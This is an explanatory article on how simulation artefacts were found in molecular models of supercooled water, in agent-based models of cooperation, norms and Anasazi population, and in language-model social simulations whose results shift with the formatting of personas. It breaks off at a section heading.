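Theorists settled one of the method's early surprises within a few years. In the late 1960s Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated hard spheres, which fly in straight lines until they collide. They measured how much of its original velocity a sphere keeps, on average, after a time $t$:

$$C(t) = \langle \mathbf{v}(0)\cdot\mathbf{v}(t)\rangle$$

Physicists had assumed that each collision is independent of earlier ones, which would make $C(t)$ fall exponentially and soon vanish. In the simulation it eventually fell as $t^{-3/2}$, so waiting ten times as long reduced it only about thirtyfold. Alder and Wainwright looked at the spheres around a moving one and found that they formed a vortex. The moving sphere pushed the spheres in front of it, and they circled round and pushed it from behind.

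The exponent follows from the fact that collisions transfer momentum without destroying it. The sphere's initial momentum diffuses through the fluid, reaching a distance proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ after a time $t$. The number of spheres within that distance grows as $t^{3/2}$, so each one's share of the momentum, including the original sphere's, shrinks as $t^{-3/2}$. In 1970 two groups of theorists derived the same law in more detail, and experimenters later found the slow decay in small particles suspended in liquids. These results confirmed that the simulation was right and that the assumption of independent collisions was wrong.

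### A second liquid in a model of water

Water is unusual in that it is densest at 4°C and expands as it cools further. In 1976 Austen Angell and Robin Speedy cooled water below −20°C without letting it freeze, and its compressibility rose sharply, as if it would undergo some transformation at a slightly lower temperature. They couldn't cool it far enough to find out, because even the purest water freezes almost instantly near −40°C, according to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018), a history of the dispute that followed.

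A simulation can go further, because a few hundred molecules may not freeze in the short time it covers. In 1992 Peter Poole, Francesco Sciortino, Ulrich Essmann and Eugene Stanley used an old model called ST2 to simulate this region. ST2 treats each water molecule as a rigid body with electric charges at fixed points. It is only loosely faithful to real water. It reproduces the density maximum and other oddities, but the maximum occurs at a temperature 46°C too high.

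At the time, Speedy attributed water's oddities to a limit beyond which the liquid becomes unstable. His theory required this limit to meet the line of density maxima when the water was under tension. In ST2 the two never met, as Palmer, Poole and colleagues recount in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, a review by researchers on one side of the later dispute. Poole's team instead found a bend in the curves of pressure against volume, which appeared just below 300 K (27°C), flattened out near 245 K, and at lower temperatures became the kind of loop that suggests two phases.

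The team proposed that deeply cooled water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other, and that the difference between them disappears at a critical point. Water has a known critical point at 374°C and 218 atmospheres, above which liquid and vapour are indistinguishable. A second critical point, at temperatures and pressures where water freezes too fast to study, could explain much of water's odd behaviour at everyday temperatures.

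A bend in a curve is only a hint, and the stronger test is a calculation of free energy. For water at density $\rho$ it is

$$F(\rho) = -k_B T \ln P(\rho)$$

where $P(\rho)$ is the probability of finding the water at that density, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. On a graph of $F$, densities that the water often visits form basins and rare densities form hills. One liquid basin means one liquid, and two equally deep basins mean two liquids that can exist side by side. If the hill between them is $4k_BT$ high, the water is about 55 times less likely to be at the top than at the bottom of a basin.

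A group at Princeton that included Pablo Debenedetti first made this calculation for ST2 in 2009 and found two liquid basins. In 2011, David Limmer and David Chandler at the University of California, Berkeley, contradicted this result in *The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition in atomistic models*. They found only one liquid basin, along with one for ice. Both groups had used ST2, so their results should have agreed.

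### Was the second liquid unfinished ice?

Limmer and Chandler improved the method by tracking both density and a quantity called $Q_6$, which is small in a liquid and large in a crystal. The ice in their simulations had the same density as the Princeton group's low-density liquid. They concluded that the Princeton group had mistaken water that was still freezing for a liquid.

Two years later they explained how this could happen. Limmer and Chandler (2013), in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*, estimated that the density of deeply cooled water settles within about ten nanoseconds, while crystal order takes a microsecond or more. A run of intermediate length samples the wrong distribution:

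$$P_{\mathrm{ne}}(\rho, Q_6, t) = P(\rho \mid Q_6)\,P_{\mathrm{ne}}(Q_6, t)$$

Here $P(\rho \mid Q_6)$, the spread of densities for a given amount of order, is already correct, but $P_{\mathrm{ne}}(Q_6, t)$, the spread of order, is still drifting towards ice. Limmer and Chandler used their own free energies in an equation for this drift to calculate what a simulator would see partway through. At ten times the relaxation time of $Q_6$ in the liquid, the calculation gave two shallow basins at low order, one with the density of the liquid and one with the density of ice, so anyone who stopped the simulation then would report two liquids.

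This was a serious objection, and at first the Princeton group could not answer it with much longer runs because its programs were too slow. The objection's weakness was that Limmer and Chandler had derived the false basin from a theory in which density settles almost at once, and had not produced it directly in a simulation.

At first, the two groups agreed to exchange molecular arrangements to make sure they were using the same model, and Limmer corresponded for months with Yang Liu, who had run the Princeton simulations. Relations worsened in 2012, when Princeton published new results before the groups had reached agreement. Debenedetti hired Jeremy Palmer to speed up the Princeton programs, which soon ran three or four times faster. The second liquid still showed no sign of ice.

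In 2014 Palmer's team published its most thorough test, in *Nature*. At 228.6 K and 2,400 bar (a bar is about one atmosphere), 192 molecules of ST2 had three free-energy basins. Two were liquids, with densities of 1.15 and 0.90 grams per cubic centimetre, and the third was ice, which had the same density as the second liquid but was far more ordered. Because free energy does not depend on how a system reaches a state, the team worked from the low-density liquid towards the ice and, in separate runs, from the ice back towards the liquid. Both directions gave the same result, which would be very unlikely if the low-density liquid were just water on its way to freezing. Five more sampling methods reproduced the two liquid basins, in runs that lasted from 20 to about 10,000 times the low-density liquid's relaxation time.

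The team also tested the assumption behind the theory of unfinished ice, that density settles faster than crystal order. In the low-density liquid, the two settled at about the same pace. Chandler objected that the theory was about the high-density liquid, so the team measured that too and found that density settled more slowly than crystal order.

Chandler (2014), in *Illusions of phase coexistence*, disputed the evidence from Palmer's team for two liquids. If two liquids meet at a boundary, the free-energy barrier between them should grow with the area of the boundary, which is proportional to $N^{2/3}$ for $N$ molecules. Palmer's team had tested four system sizes, from 192 to 600 molecules, and reported that the barrier grew as expected. Chandler showed that growth proportional to $N$ fitted the same four points. He also thought the shape of the low-density free-energy basin suggested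 a glass, which is disordered like a liquid but too sluggish to flow.

Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) replied that the exponent comes from theory and the data only have to be consistent with it. They added that Berkeley's own figures for freezing in another model fitted four different exponents equally well. Chandler was right that such a small range of sizes cannot establish the exponent, and the Princeton group acknowledged this. But the group's case rested mainly on the agreement between the six methods, and Chandler gave no specific reason in his comment why all six should fail in the same way.

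In 2015 Frank Smallenburg and Sciortino took a different approach. They altered ST2 so that its bonds could bend by up to 11.5 degrees, which made ice less stable than the two liquids at the temperature of the critical point. With no tendency for ice to form, the two liquids remained, so neither could be partly formed ice. The researchers could also trace the transition continuously back to the original model. This was strong evidence that ST2 has two liquids, but it did not explain why Berkeley had found only one.

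### The flaw in the Berkeley program

At a conference in Bristol in 2013, Palmer first suggested publicly that the Berkeley code had a bug, after Chandler challenged him to say what was wrong with it. Late that year the Princeton group asked for the code and did not get it. In 2014 the group announced that it would publish its own code, hoping Berkeley would do the same, but its requests went unanswered for more than two years. Limmer later told Physics Today that he had been willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable by outsiders.

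In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group asked again, appealed to the journal's editors, and received a working version. Palmer took about a week to identify three or four places where a mistake might be, and the team spent a few months testing them.

The Berkeley program used a method called hybrid Monte Carlo, which normally works like this.

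1. Give the molecules random velocities suited to the chosen temperature.
2. Run molecular dynamics for a short burst.
3. Accept the new arrangement with probability $\min\left(1, e^{-(\Delta K+\Delta U)/k_BT}\right)$, where $\Delta K$ and $\Delta U$ are the changes in kinetic and potential energy. Otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat many times.

The acceptance rule gives correct results only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that molecules have in equilibrium. The Berkeley program instead swapped the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules. This did not properly account for the rigidity of ST2's molecules, whose atoms have to move together.

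With the program set to 300 K, the molecules began each burst travelling as if they were at about 597 K and rotating as if at about 3 K. These average 300 K, so checking only the total kinetic energy would not have revealed the fault. The fault affected which arrangements the program accepted, and the simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees hotter than its setting. The Berkeley group had in effect been simulating ST2 above its critical point, where there is only one liquid.

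Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published the diagnosis in April 2018 in *Comment on “The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition”*. Their most persuasive evidence came from running the Berkeley program both unchanged and with corrected starting velocities. The unchanged program reproduced the single liquid basin that Limmer and Chandler had published, while the corrected version produced two liquid basins.

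Chandler died in April 2017, and Limmer has continued to defend the work. He told Physics Today that there is "no reason why in principle" velocities must start in one particular way, and that many methods use invented motions to help a simulation reach equilibrium. Palmer and colleagues accept the principle, but point out that different starting velocities require a different acceptance rule and that the Berkeley program kept the standard one. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* invited Limmer to respond to the diagnosis, but his reply did not pass peer review.

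If the Berkeley developers thought that swapping velocities produced the standard distribution, the flaw was an implementation error. Limmer's defence suggests that they knew the method was unusual and considered it harmless, which would make the flaw an artefact. Palmer complained that nobody could have reproduced the method from the published description, so other researchers had no chance to question it.

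### Checks that do not depend on the answer

For years, each group had judged the other's program mainly by the result in dispute. Checks based on statistical mechanics can test a program without relying on that result. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), a conference talk, reported that three such checks easily detected the flaw in the Berkeley program.

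One law that the Berkeley program broke is equipartition. In equilibrium, each independent way of moving carries an average kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}k_BT$. A rigid molecule can travel in three directions and rotate about three axes, so a chemist can calculate its temperature in two ways:

$$T_{\mathrm{travel}} = \frac{m\langle v^2\rangle}{3k_B}, \qquad T_{\mathrm{rotation}} = \frac{\langle I_1\omega_1^2 + I_2\omega_2^2 + I_3\omega_3^2\rangle}{3k_B}$$

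Here $m$ is the molecule's mass, $v$ its speed, $I$ its moments of inertia, and $\omega$ its rates of rotation. The two temperatures must agree.

The program's energies also departed from the Boltzmann distribution. At a fixed volume, the probability that a system has potential energy $E$ is proportional to $\Omega(E)\,e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $\Omega(E)$ counts the arrangements with that energy. Nobody knows $\Omega(E)$ for water, but it is the same at every temperature. A chemist can therefore run the program at two temperatures and cancel it out:

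$$\ln\frac{P_2(E)}{P_1(E)} = \text{constant} + \left(\frac{1}{k_BT_1} - \frac{1}{k_BT_2}\right)E$$

The result should be a straight line with a known slope. If a program set to 230 and 240 K is really sampling water at 270 and 280 K, the slope will be about 27% too shallow. Anyone can see this error without knowing how many liquid phases the model has.

The Berkeley program also gave the wrong energies for ST2 at ordinary pressure, where two independent programs agreed with each other. The flaw was therefore visible under conditions nobody disputed.

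Checking equipartition also catches a well-known artefact of temperature control. Many simulations use a thermostat, a rule that keeps the temperature near a chosen value, and one simple kind multiplies every velocity by the same factor. Over time this can transfer energy from fast vibrations to slow movements of the whole system. Eventually the molecules stop moving relative to one another and drift or spin as a single frozen lump, which chemists call a "flying ice cube". *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) credits Harvey and colleagues with the first account of the problem and lists their three remedies: assigning new velocities instead of rescaling the old ones, removing the motion of the centre of mass, or using a better rescaling method.

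*Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms* (2018) shows that simple velocity rescaling and the popular Berendsen thermostat systematically shift energy between kinds of motion. Both keep the total kinetic energy near its target, so the temperature looks correct while energy collects in the wrong motions. A newer method, which lets the kinetic energy vary as it would in equilibrium, does not cause this error. The main result of one highly cited study turned out to be entirely an artefact of the Berendsen thermostat, yet use of the faulty methods was still growing.

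Simulations of rigid water can also violate equipartition if their time steps are too long. *Consequences of the failure of equipartition for the p-V behavior* (2024) examines the effects on liquid water and on a small protein surrounded by it.

### Does real water have two liquids?

Correcting the Berkeley program settled that ST2 has two liquid phases. When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether this brought an answer about real water any closer, he said no. ST2's molecules form a more orderly network than real water molecules do, and both sides agree that another water model, mW, has only one liquid phase. A model can therefore resemble water in many respects and have either one liquid phase or two.

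Chemists have since derived the forces from quantum mechanics instead of from measurements of water. In *Liquid-liquid transition in water from first principles*, Gartner, Piaggi and colleagues (2022) used a neural network that had learned the forces from quantum calculations. They ran simulations at 235 K, starting from both low-density and high-density water. All the water ended up low-density at 3,000 bar and high-density at 3,400 bar. At 3,200 bar it switched repeatedly between long-lived low-density and high-density states. Two other sampling methods gave consistent results.

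The researchers trained the network on data from ordinary liquid water and various ices, and did not choose any examples to show a transition between liquids, so they had not built the result in directly. But the quantum calculations were approximate, and are known to make the bonds between water molecules too strong. Gartner and colleagues think this may have put their critical point at too high a temperature and pressure.

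*Constraints on the location of the liquid-liquid critical point in water* (Sciortino, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a different quantum-based model and microsecond-long simulations that took several years. These simulations also produced two liquids, but the critical point was 44 K colder and at less than half the pressure. The quantum-based results strengthen the case that the second liquid is more than a quirk of ST2, but they give different temperatures and pressures at which an experimenter should look for it.

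*Experimental evidence of a liquid-liquid critical point in supercooled water* (You, Ladd-Parada and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment, led by Kyung Hwan Kim and Anders Nilsson, in the region that the simulations had indicated. The team started with amorphous ice, a solid without crystal structure that has a high-density and a low-density form. They held the high-density samples at 115 K and the low-density samples at 135 K, then heated them with an infrared laser pulse lasting about five nanoseconds. The water had little time to expand during the pulse, so its pressure rose, then fell as it expanded. A 50-femtosecond X-ray pulse recorded how the molecules were arranged at a chosen moment, from 12.6 nanoseconds to microseconds after the heating. The team used a fresh spot on the sample for every shot.

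With the dense ice, the outcome depended on the energy of the laser.

| Laser energy (J/cm²) | What the X-rays showed as the pressure fell |
|---|---|
| 3 | A little airy liquid appeared beside the dense liquid |
| 11 | The dense liquid turned completely into airy liquid within a microsecond |
| 15 | One broad signal replaced the two separate ones and changed slowly, with the strongest variations in density |
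| 20 | The signal shifted smoothly from dense to airy |

Near a critical point, physicists expect an abrupt change to become smooth at higher temperatures. But the team's four temperature estimates range only from 205 to 213 K, with errors of up to 4 K, and the two highest are the same. The order of the rows depends more on the laser energy than on the temperatures.

The airy ice provided a different kind of evidence. Its temperature rose quickly with laser energy up to about 5 J/cm² and then almost levelled off. The water was absorbing more heat without getting much warmer, so its heat capacity must have been rising. The team fitted the data with

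$$C_P = a\,(T_c - T)^{-1.26} + c$$

where $C_P$ is the heat capacity, $T_c$ is the critical temperature and $a$ and $c$ are constants. The exponent is the one that theory predicts for this type of critical point. The fit gave 210 ± 8 K, or about −63°C. The team did not measure the critical pressure directly. It estimated 1,002 ± 151 bar by combining the temperature and density with an extrapolated equation for the properties of water.

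| Estimate | Critical temperature (K) | Critical pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| ST2, Princeton's 2009 calculation | 237 ± 4 | 1,670 ± 240 |
| Gartner and colleagues, quantum-based simulation | 242 ± 5 | 2,950 ± 150 |
| Sciortino and colleagues, quantum-based simulation | about 198 | about 1,250 |
| You and colleagues, X-ray experiment | 210 ± 8 | 1,002 ± 151 |

Nilsson said "Now we have found that such a point exists" in *X‐ray laser permits insights into anomalies of water* (2026), a press release from the MPI for Polymer Research, one of the institutes involved. The paper is more cautious and says that the results "suggest" the team had probed near a critical point. The team could not obtain a reliable value for one important measurement, the correlation length. This is the distance over which molecules influence one another, and it should grow without limit near a critical point. Francesco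 Paesani, a co-author of the 2025 simulations, told Physics Today for *Experiment closes in on a second critical point of water* (2026) that the work "does not close the subject". He thinks the question has changed from whether the critical point exists to how precisely researchers can describe it.

Other physicists doubt that the experiment has got that far. Pabst and Hassanali (2026), in *Reinterpreting ultrafast experiments on supercooled water*, argue that a glass transition could have caused the rise in heat capacity. When molecules need longer to rearrange than an experiment allows, a cold liquid behaves like a solid. As it warms, the molecules start to move and can take up more heat, so the heat capacity jumps. Faster heating pushes this jump to a higher temperature. It occurs roughly where

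$$q\,\frac{d\tau}{dT} \approx 1$$

in absolute value, with $q$ the heating rate and $\tau$ the time that the molecules need to rearrange. With heating as fast as in the experiment, that could happen close to the proposed critical temperature.

Pabst and Hassanali simulated 512 water molecules, cooled them to 135 K, then heated them at two rates, about 4 and 13 K per nanosecond. The heat capacity began to rise at a similar temperature to the experiment and increased by about as much. They then fitted a standard mathematical description of glass transitions to the slower runs. The fitted description predicted the heat capacity curve for the faster runs without adjustment, although it doesn't include a second liquid.

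This shows that the rise in heat capacity need not come from a critical point, but it does not rule one out. In the simulations, the structure of the water changed at about the temperature where the molecules began to move, so Pabst and Hassanali could not fully separate the two effects. The change from abrupt to smooth behaviour in the dense ice is separate evidence. Pabst and Hassanali suspect that glassy behaviour also explains earlier results from Nilsson's group. In 2026, Nilsson and the chemist Valeria Molinero were publicly disputing what the group's decompression experiments showed.

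The disagreement depends largely on how fast water molecules move near 200 K. You's team relied on simulations in which freshly heated amorphous ice flowed like a liquid within 20 picoseconds. In Pabst and Hassanali's simulations, the molecules took more than a nanosecond to rearrange at the temperatures where the heat capacity rose. Pabst and Hassanali suggest cooling liquid water very quickly near the proposed critical pressure, instead of heating ice, if such an experiment is feasible.

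## What lay behind surprising results in simulations of societies?

People who simulate societies have no equivalent of the exact laws that exposed the flaw in the Berkeley water program, and they often lack measurements too. They usually use agent-based models, in which individual agents, such as people or households, meet, copy, help or punish one another while the researcher watches what happens to the group. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, is a famous example. Its agents respond only to who lives near them, and separate neighbourhoods form without anyone planning them.

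Modellers have often chosen their agents' rules simply because the rules sounded plausible. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe how this counted against the method after 2010, when digital records of behaviour became plentiful and journals began to ask for comparisons with real data, which many modellers could not provide. Other researchers could almost never replicate published models, and they found that some results came from software bugs. In the models of cooperation and punishment that follow, "faithful" means only that the program obeys its stated rules, because nobody had checked its output against a real society.

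### Agents that help their own kind

In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model of cooperation in *Nature*. Reciprocity is a common explanation of why unrelated individuals make sacrifices to help one another, which is that they expect a favour in return or a good reputation. The agents in this model remember nothing, so reciprocity is impossible. Each of the 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance, which is the largest difference between its own tag and another agent's at which it will still help.

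1. Each agent meets three others, chosen at random.
2. Agent A helps agent B if $|t_A - t_B| \le T_A$, where $t$ is a tag and $T_A$ is A's tolerance. B gains 1 point and A loses 0.1.
3. The program compares each agent's score with that of another agent picked at random, and copies the tag and tolerance of the higher scorer into the next generation.
4. Each agent in the new generation has a 10% chance of getting a completely new tag and a 10% chance of a small random change in its tolerance. The program resets any negative tolerance to zero.

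In a simulation by Riolo and colleagues, agents helped others whose tags differed from their own by no more than their tolerance. Over 30,000 generations, they helped in 73.6% of their meetings, although their average tolerance was only 0.019. This was surprising because selection ought to favour agents that accept help and give none. The rate hardly changed when helping reduced an agent's fitness by three times as much. The researchers concluded that this kind of helping "can establish cooperation without reciprocity".

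In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) tested the model by writing two new versions of the program. The new versions agreed closely with each other, but not always with the published results.

| Meetings per agent | Published help rate (%) | First new version (%) | Second new version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
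| 4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 |

The large gap at two meetings came from how the programs handled ties. Under the published rules, the agent with the higher score received an offspring, but the rules did not cover equal scores. The new versions broke ties at random. When Edmonds and Hales let the current agent survive every tie, the help rate at two meetings fell from 42.6% to 4.4%, almost exactly the published figure.

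A tie-breaking rule can matter this much because most scores are zero when few agents help, so ties are common. If the current agent always survives a tie, the program makes few copies. If the program breaks ties at random, some agents disappear and others leave two copies with exactly the same tag. Those identical copies were responsible for nearly all the cooperation.

Edmonds and Hales showed this by changing one symbol. In the original model, an agent helped another if the difference between their tags was less than or equal to its tolerance. Edmonds and Hales required the difference to be strictly less, and help fell to 0.0% at every number of meetings they tried. The change mattered because copies of the same agent have identical tags. It would hardly matter among unrelated agents, since two tags drawn at random from a continuous range almost never match exactly. Under the original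 rule, even an agent with zero tolerance had to help its copies, so the model contained no agent that could take help from its own copies and refuse to return it.

Two further experiments confirmed the explanation. In one, Edmonds and Hales fixed every tolerance at zero, which removed the mechanism supposed to produce the cooperation. With random tie-breaking and three meetings, agents still helped 75.3% of the time, slightly more than before. With the original tie-breaking, help never started because all the agents began with different tags, so every score stayed at zero and the program made no copies.

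In the other experiment, they added slight random noise to each tag as the program copied it. The copies were then very similar but not identical, and help fell to 4.0%. If similarity had been enough, as the original paper claimed, such a small difference should not have mattered.

Edmonds and Hales concluded more narrowly that cooperation can arise without reciprocity if agents must help others with identical tags and groups of identical agents can copy themselves exactly. Riolo and colleagues had presented similarity as the cause, so the "or equal to" is best described as an artefact.

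Both new programs contained the misleading rule because they followed the published description, which included it, so their close agreement did not reveal the problem. An independent re-implementation can reveal a coding mistake or a missing detail, such as the treatment of ties, but it will reproduce any assumption that the description states openly and its readers misunderstand. The agreement was still useful because, as Edmonds and Hales point out, having two matching programs let them analyse and criticise the original with confidence.

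In 2002 Roberts and Sherratt found the same weakness in a different way. They let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse to help even its own copies, and the help rate dropped to about 1.5%. Riolo and colleagues disputed their conclusion, but accepted that the model produced cooperation only under some conditions. Spector and Klein later identified one such condition. When they arranged the agents in a ring and let each deal only with its immediate neighbours, the help rate recovered to 55.8%, even though agents could still refuse to help their copies. Tags may therefore support cooperation in some populations, but the original model did not show that similarity alone was enough.

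### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

Some conclusions depend on how long a model runs. Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) used a simulation to study how a group without a central authority could keep its members from cheating. Each of 20 agents had a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. In every round, each agent had one opportunity to cheat, with a random probability $S$ that any given member of the group would see it. The agent cheated if its boldness was greater than $S$, gaining 3 points while everyone else lost 1. A witness punished the cheat with a probability equal to the witness's vengefulness, in which case the cheat lost 9 points and the witness lost 2. After four rounds, the highest scorers left two offspring each and the lowest left none.

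Punishing others lowers an agent's own score, so agents that leave it to others do better, and Axelrod concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees cheating and fails to punish it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold every time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations they saw what Axelrod had seen, but as the runs continued, the norm usually collapsed. They also showed mathematically that the starting conditions, which Axelrod had thought important, make no difference in the long run. Random mutation can eventually move the population from any combination of traits to any other, so the long-run share of time it spends in each one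 does not depend on where it began.

A short calculation shows why the norm is fragile. Suppose that everyone punishes every offence they see. A cheat gains 3 points and takes 1 from each rival, which puts it 4 points ahead. Each of the 19 others has a chance $S$ of seeing the offence, so the cheat can expect to lose $19 \times 9 \times S = 171S$ points, while each rival can expect to spend $2S$ on punishing. The cheat's expected lead is

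$$3 + 1 - 171S + 2S = 4 - 169S$$

which is positive only if $S$ is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Agents therefore stop cheating except when hardly anyone could see them.

This success undermines the norm. An agent's only reason to punish is to avoid being punished for not punishing. When offences are rare and hard to see, an agent that ignores one will probably escape notice, and vengefulness makes almost no difference to anyone's score. Vengefulness can then drift by chance as the program copies agents into each new generation. If it has drifted low enough by the time an agent cheats, cheating raises that agent's score and the norm collapses.

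Galan and Izquierdo also changed several of the model's settings, one at a time.

| Metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Took hold in almost every run |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation one-tenth as frequent | Collapsed much sooner |
| Metanorm penalty and its cost cut to one-tenth | Collapsed quickly |
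| Gain from cheating raised from 3 to 10 | Took hold in almost every run |
| Offspring decided by random pairwise contests | Collapsed quickly and almost always |

The original penalties were extreme. In a single round an agent could gain 3 points by cheating, lose 171 for being bold and lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought the smaller metanorm penalties were more realistic, since people may complain to a colleague who arrives late but seldom to those who don't complain about it.

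A larger gain from cheating helps sustain the norm, which looks like a mistake at first because a stronger temptation ought to weaken it. The larger gain raises the break-even value of $S$ to 11/169, or about 6.5%. Agents then cheat often enough, and visibly enough, for others to catch those who let offences pass, and this keeps vengefulness high. The result depends on the assumption that an agent is always as ready to punish bystanders as it is to punish cheats. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without that link, because agents could then obey the norm and leave the burden of enforcing it to others.

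Axelrod had no particular reason to prefer one way of choosing offspring over another, so the influence of that choice is an artefact in the same sense as the "or equal to" in the tag model. The norm's early success in the short runs, however, was a real but temporary consequence of the rules, like the energy recurrence at Los Alamos. Galan and Izquierdo did not blame Axelrod for missing the collapse, because the computing power needed to see it did not exist in 1986. It is also unclear whether the long run is what matters for a real society. Nobody has established how much time a generation in the model represents, so a hundred generations could be a brief interval or longer than any human institution has lasted.

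### A valley that emptied too soon

A few agent-based models can be compared with a historical record. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, lived in Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona until about 1300. Archaeologists have estimated how many households lived there each year, and tree rings, pollen and soils show how farming conditions changed. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) used these records to build Artificial Anasazi, a model of the valley from 800 to 1350. According to *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, its original purpose was to test whether environmental changes could have caused the valley's people to disappear suddenly.

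Each agent is a household of five people that needs 800 kilograms of maize a year. Households can store maize for up to two years and must live within 1,600 metres of their fields. A household that expects too little food looks for a better plot and leaves the valley if it cannot find one. With suitable settings, the number of simulated households follows the rise and fall of the real population fairly well. But some simulated households stayed when the real valley emptied.

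The modellers treated this mismatch as a finding about history. The simulated valley could still feed a smaller population after the real inhabitants had left, so poor harvests could explain a decline but not a complete departure. Science News' *Could the Anasazi have stayed?* reported the conclusion that drought was not the only cause of the collapse. The last families may have left for a reason outside the model, such as a social motive for following their neighbours. This reasoning is sound only if the model simulates farming accurately, because overestimating the harvest would also leave too many households in the simulated valley.

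Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and asked what made it fit. The harvest from a plot is

$$H = y\,q\,H_a\,(1+\varepsilon)$$

where $y$ is the expected yield for that kind of land in a year that wet or dry, $q$ is the quality of the soil, $H_a$ is an adjustment that applies to every harvest, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The default value of $H_a$ was 1 and the default spread of $\varepsilon$ was 0.1. The parameter table in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* gives best-fitting values of 0.56 and 0.4, which means that the simulated population matched the real one only after the modeller had cut every harvest by nearly half and made harvests much less predictable.

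These two numbers largely determine the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households its land can feed. Janssen compared the full model with a much simpler one that has no agents and sets the population equal to the carrying capacity. The rules for how households behave improved the fit with history only modestly, so the full model's fit is not strong evidence that the simulated households made decisions as real ones did.

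The real valley was empty after 1300, but the model still has households there. If the population mostly follows the carrying capacity, as Janssen's result suggests, those households mainly reflect how much maize the model allows the land to produce, which depends on a number chosen to fit the earlier centuries. The claim that people could have stayed is still reasonable, but it relies more on reconstructed harvests than on the agents' behavior. Critics have also objected that the model is only one candidate explanation for the valley's history, as each of the two beech-forest models was for the forest's patches.

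### Societies of language models

Since 2023, researchers have built agent-based models in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, decide what the agents do. Each agent gets a description of a person, called a persona, and a record of recent events, and the language model produces the agent's next action or remark. The modeller no longer writes a rule for when to cooperate or whom to trust. In an early example, agents in a small virtual town formed relationships and passed on news. Such agents seem far more like people than agents with a tag and a tolerance, but nobody can read the rules they follow.

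Larooij and Törnberg examined how the builders of 35 of these societies had checked them. In 22 of the studies, subjective judgement was the only kind of main test, and 15 of those used no other checks at all. Researchers, paid online workers or other language models judged whether the agents seemed believable, or the builders argued that events in the simulation resembled something familiar from social science. Most of the studies reported a single run, although the same starting point can lead to different results. None tested the effect of changing the model's settings as thoroughly as Larooij and Törnberg think necessary, partly because language models make each run expensive.

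Even careful comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. Many of the simulated societies imitate social media to predict how a change to the platform would affect its users. Their builders tended to check whether the agents' posts read like human posts, but whom the agents answer, and when, matters much more for such predictions. Where researchers did compare behaviour, they found differences. In one simulation of Reddit, agents were more inclined than people to follow the first vote on a comment. Developers who test AI agents with language models as simulated users face the same problem.

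*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far the results can depend on details that a modeller would probably ignore. The team had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to earn as much as possible, but the team wrote it as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

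Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated almost all the time when their persona was written in prose, but 76 percentage points less often when it was written as a list. The same change moved cooperation by only about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the format they chose, researchers could have reported that GPT-5.2 agents sustain cooperation or that they do not, even though the program worked as intended in both cases.

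In October, the team examined the effect more closely. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared games between two copies of a language model with games between the model and four simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied its opponent's last move. Switching from prose to a list had a larger effect when two copies played each other, by the amount shown in the last column of the table.

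| Language model | Prose to list, May (points) | Largest difference between any two formats, October (points) | Extra effect of playing a copy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 36.0 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the simple programs and by 75 against another copy of itself. One possible reason is that two players who respond to each other can turn a single early defection into a long series of retaliations. For DeepSeek, playing a copy made the effect smaller, so testing one agent by itself does not reliably show how a group will behave.

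The result should be read with some caution, because the comparison depends on the three personas meaning the same thing, and a list may emphasise the goal of earning points more than a paragraph does. The program also counted an answer as a defection if it could not interpret it after one retry, so a format that led to more garbled answers would have appeared to reduce cooperation. The team sensibly recorded such answers. Despite both problems, the result is no less a warning to modellers, who routinely choose a format without testing another.

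### How much testing a claim needs

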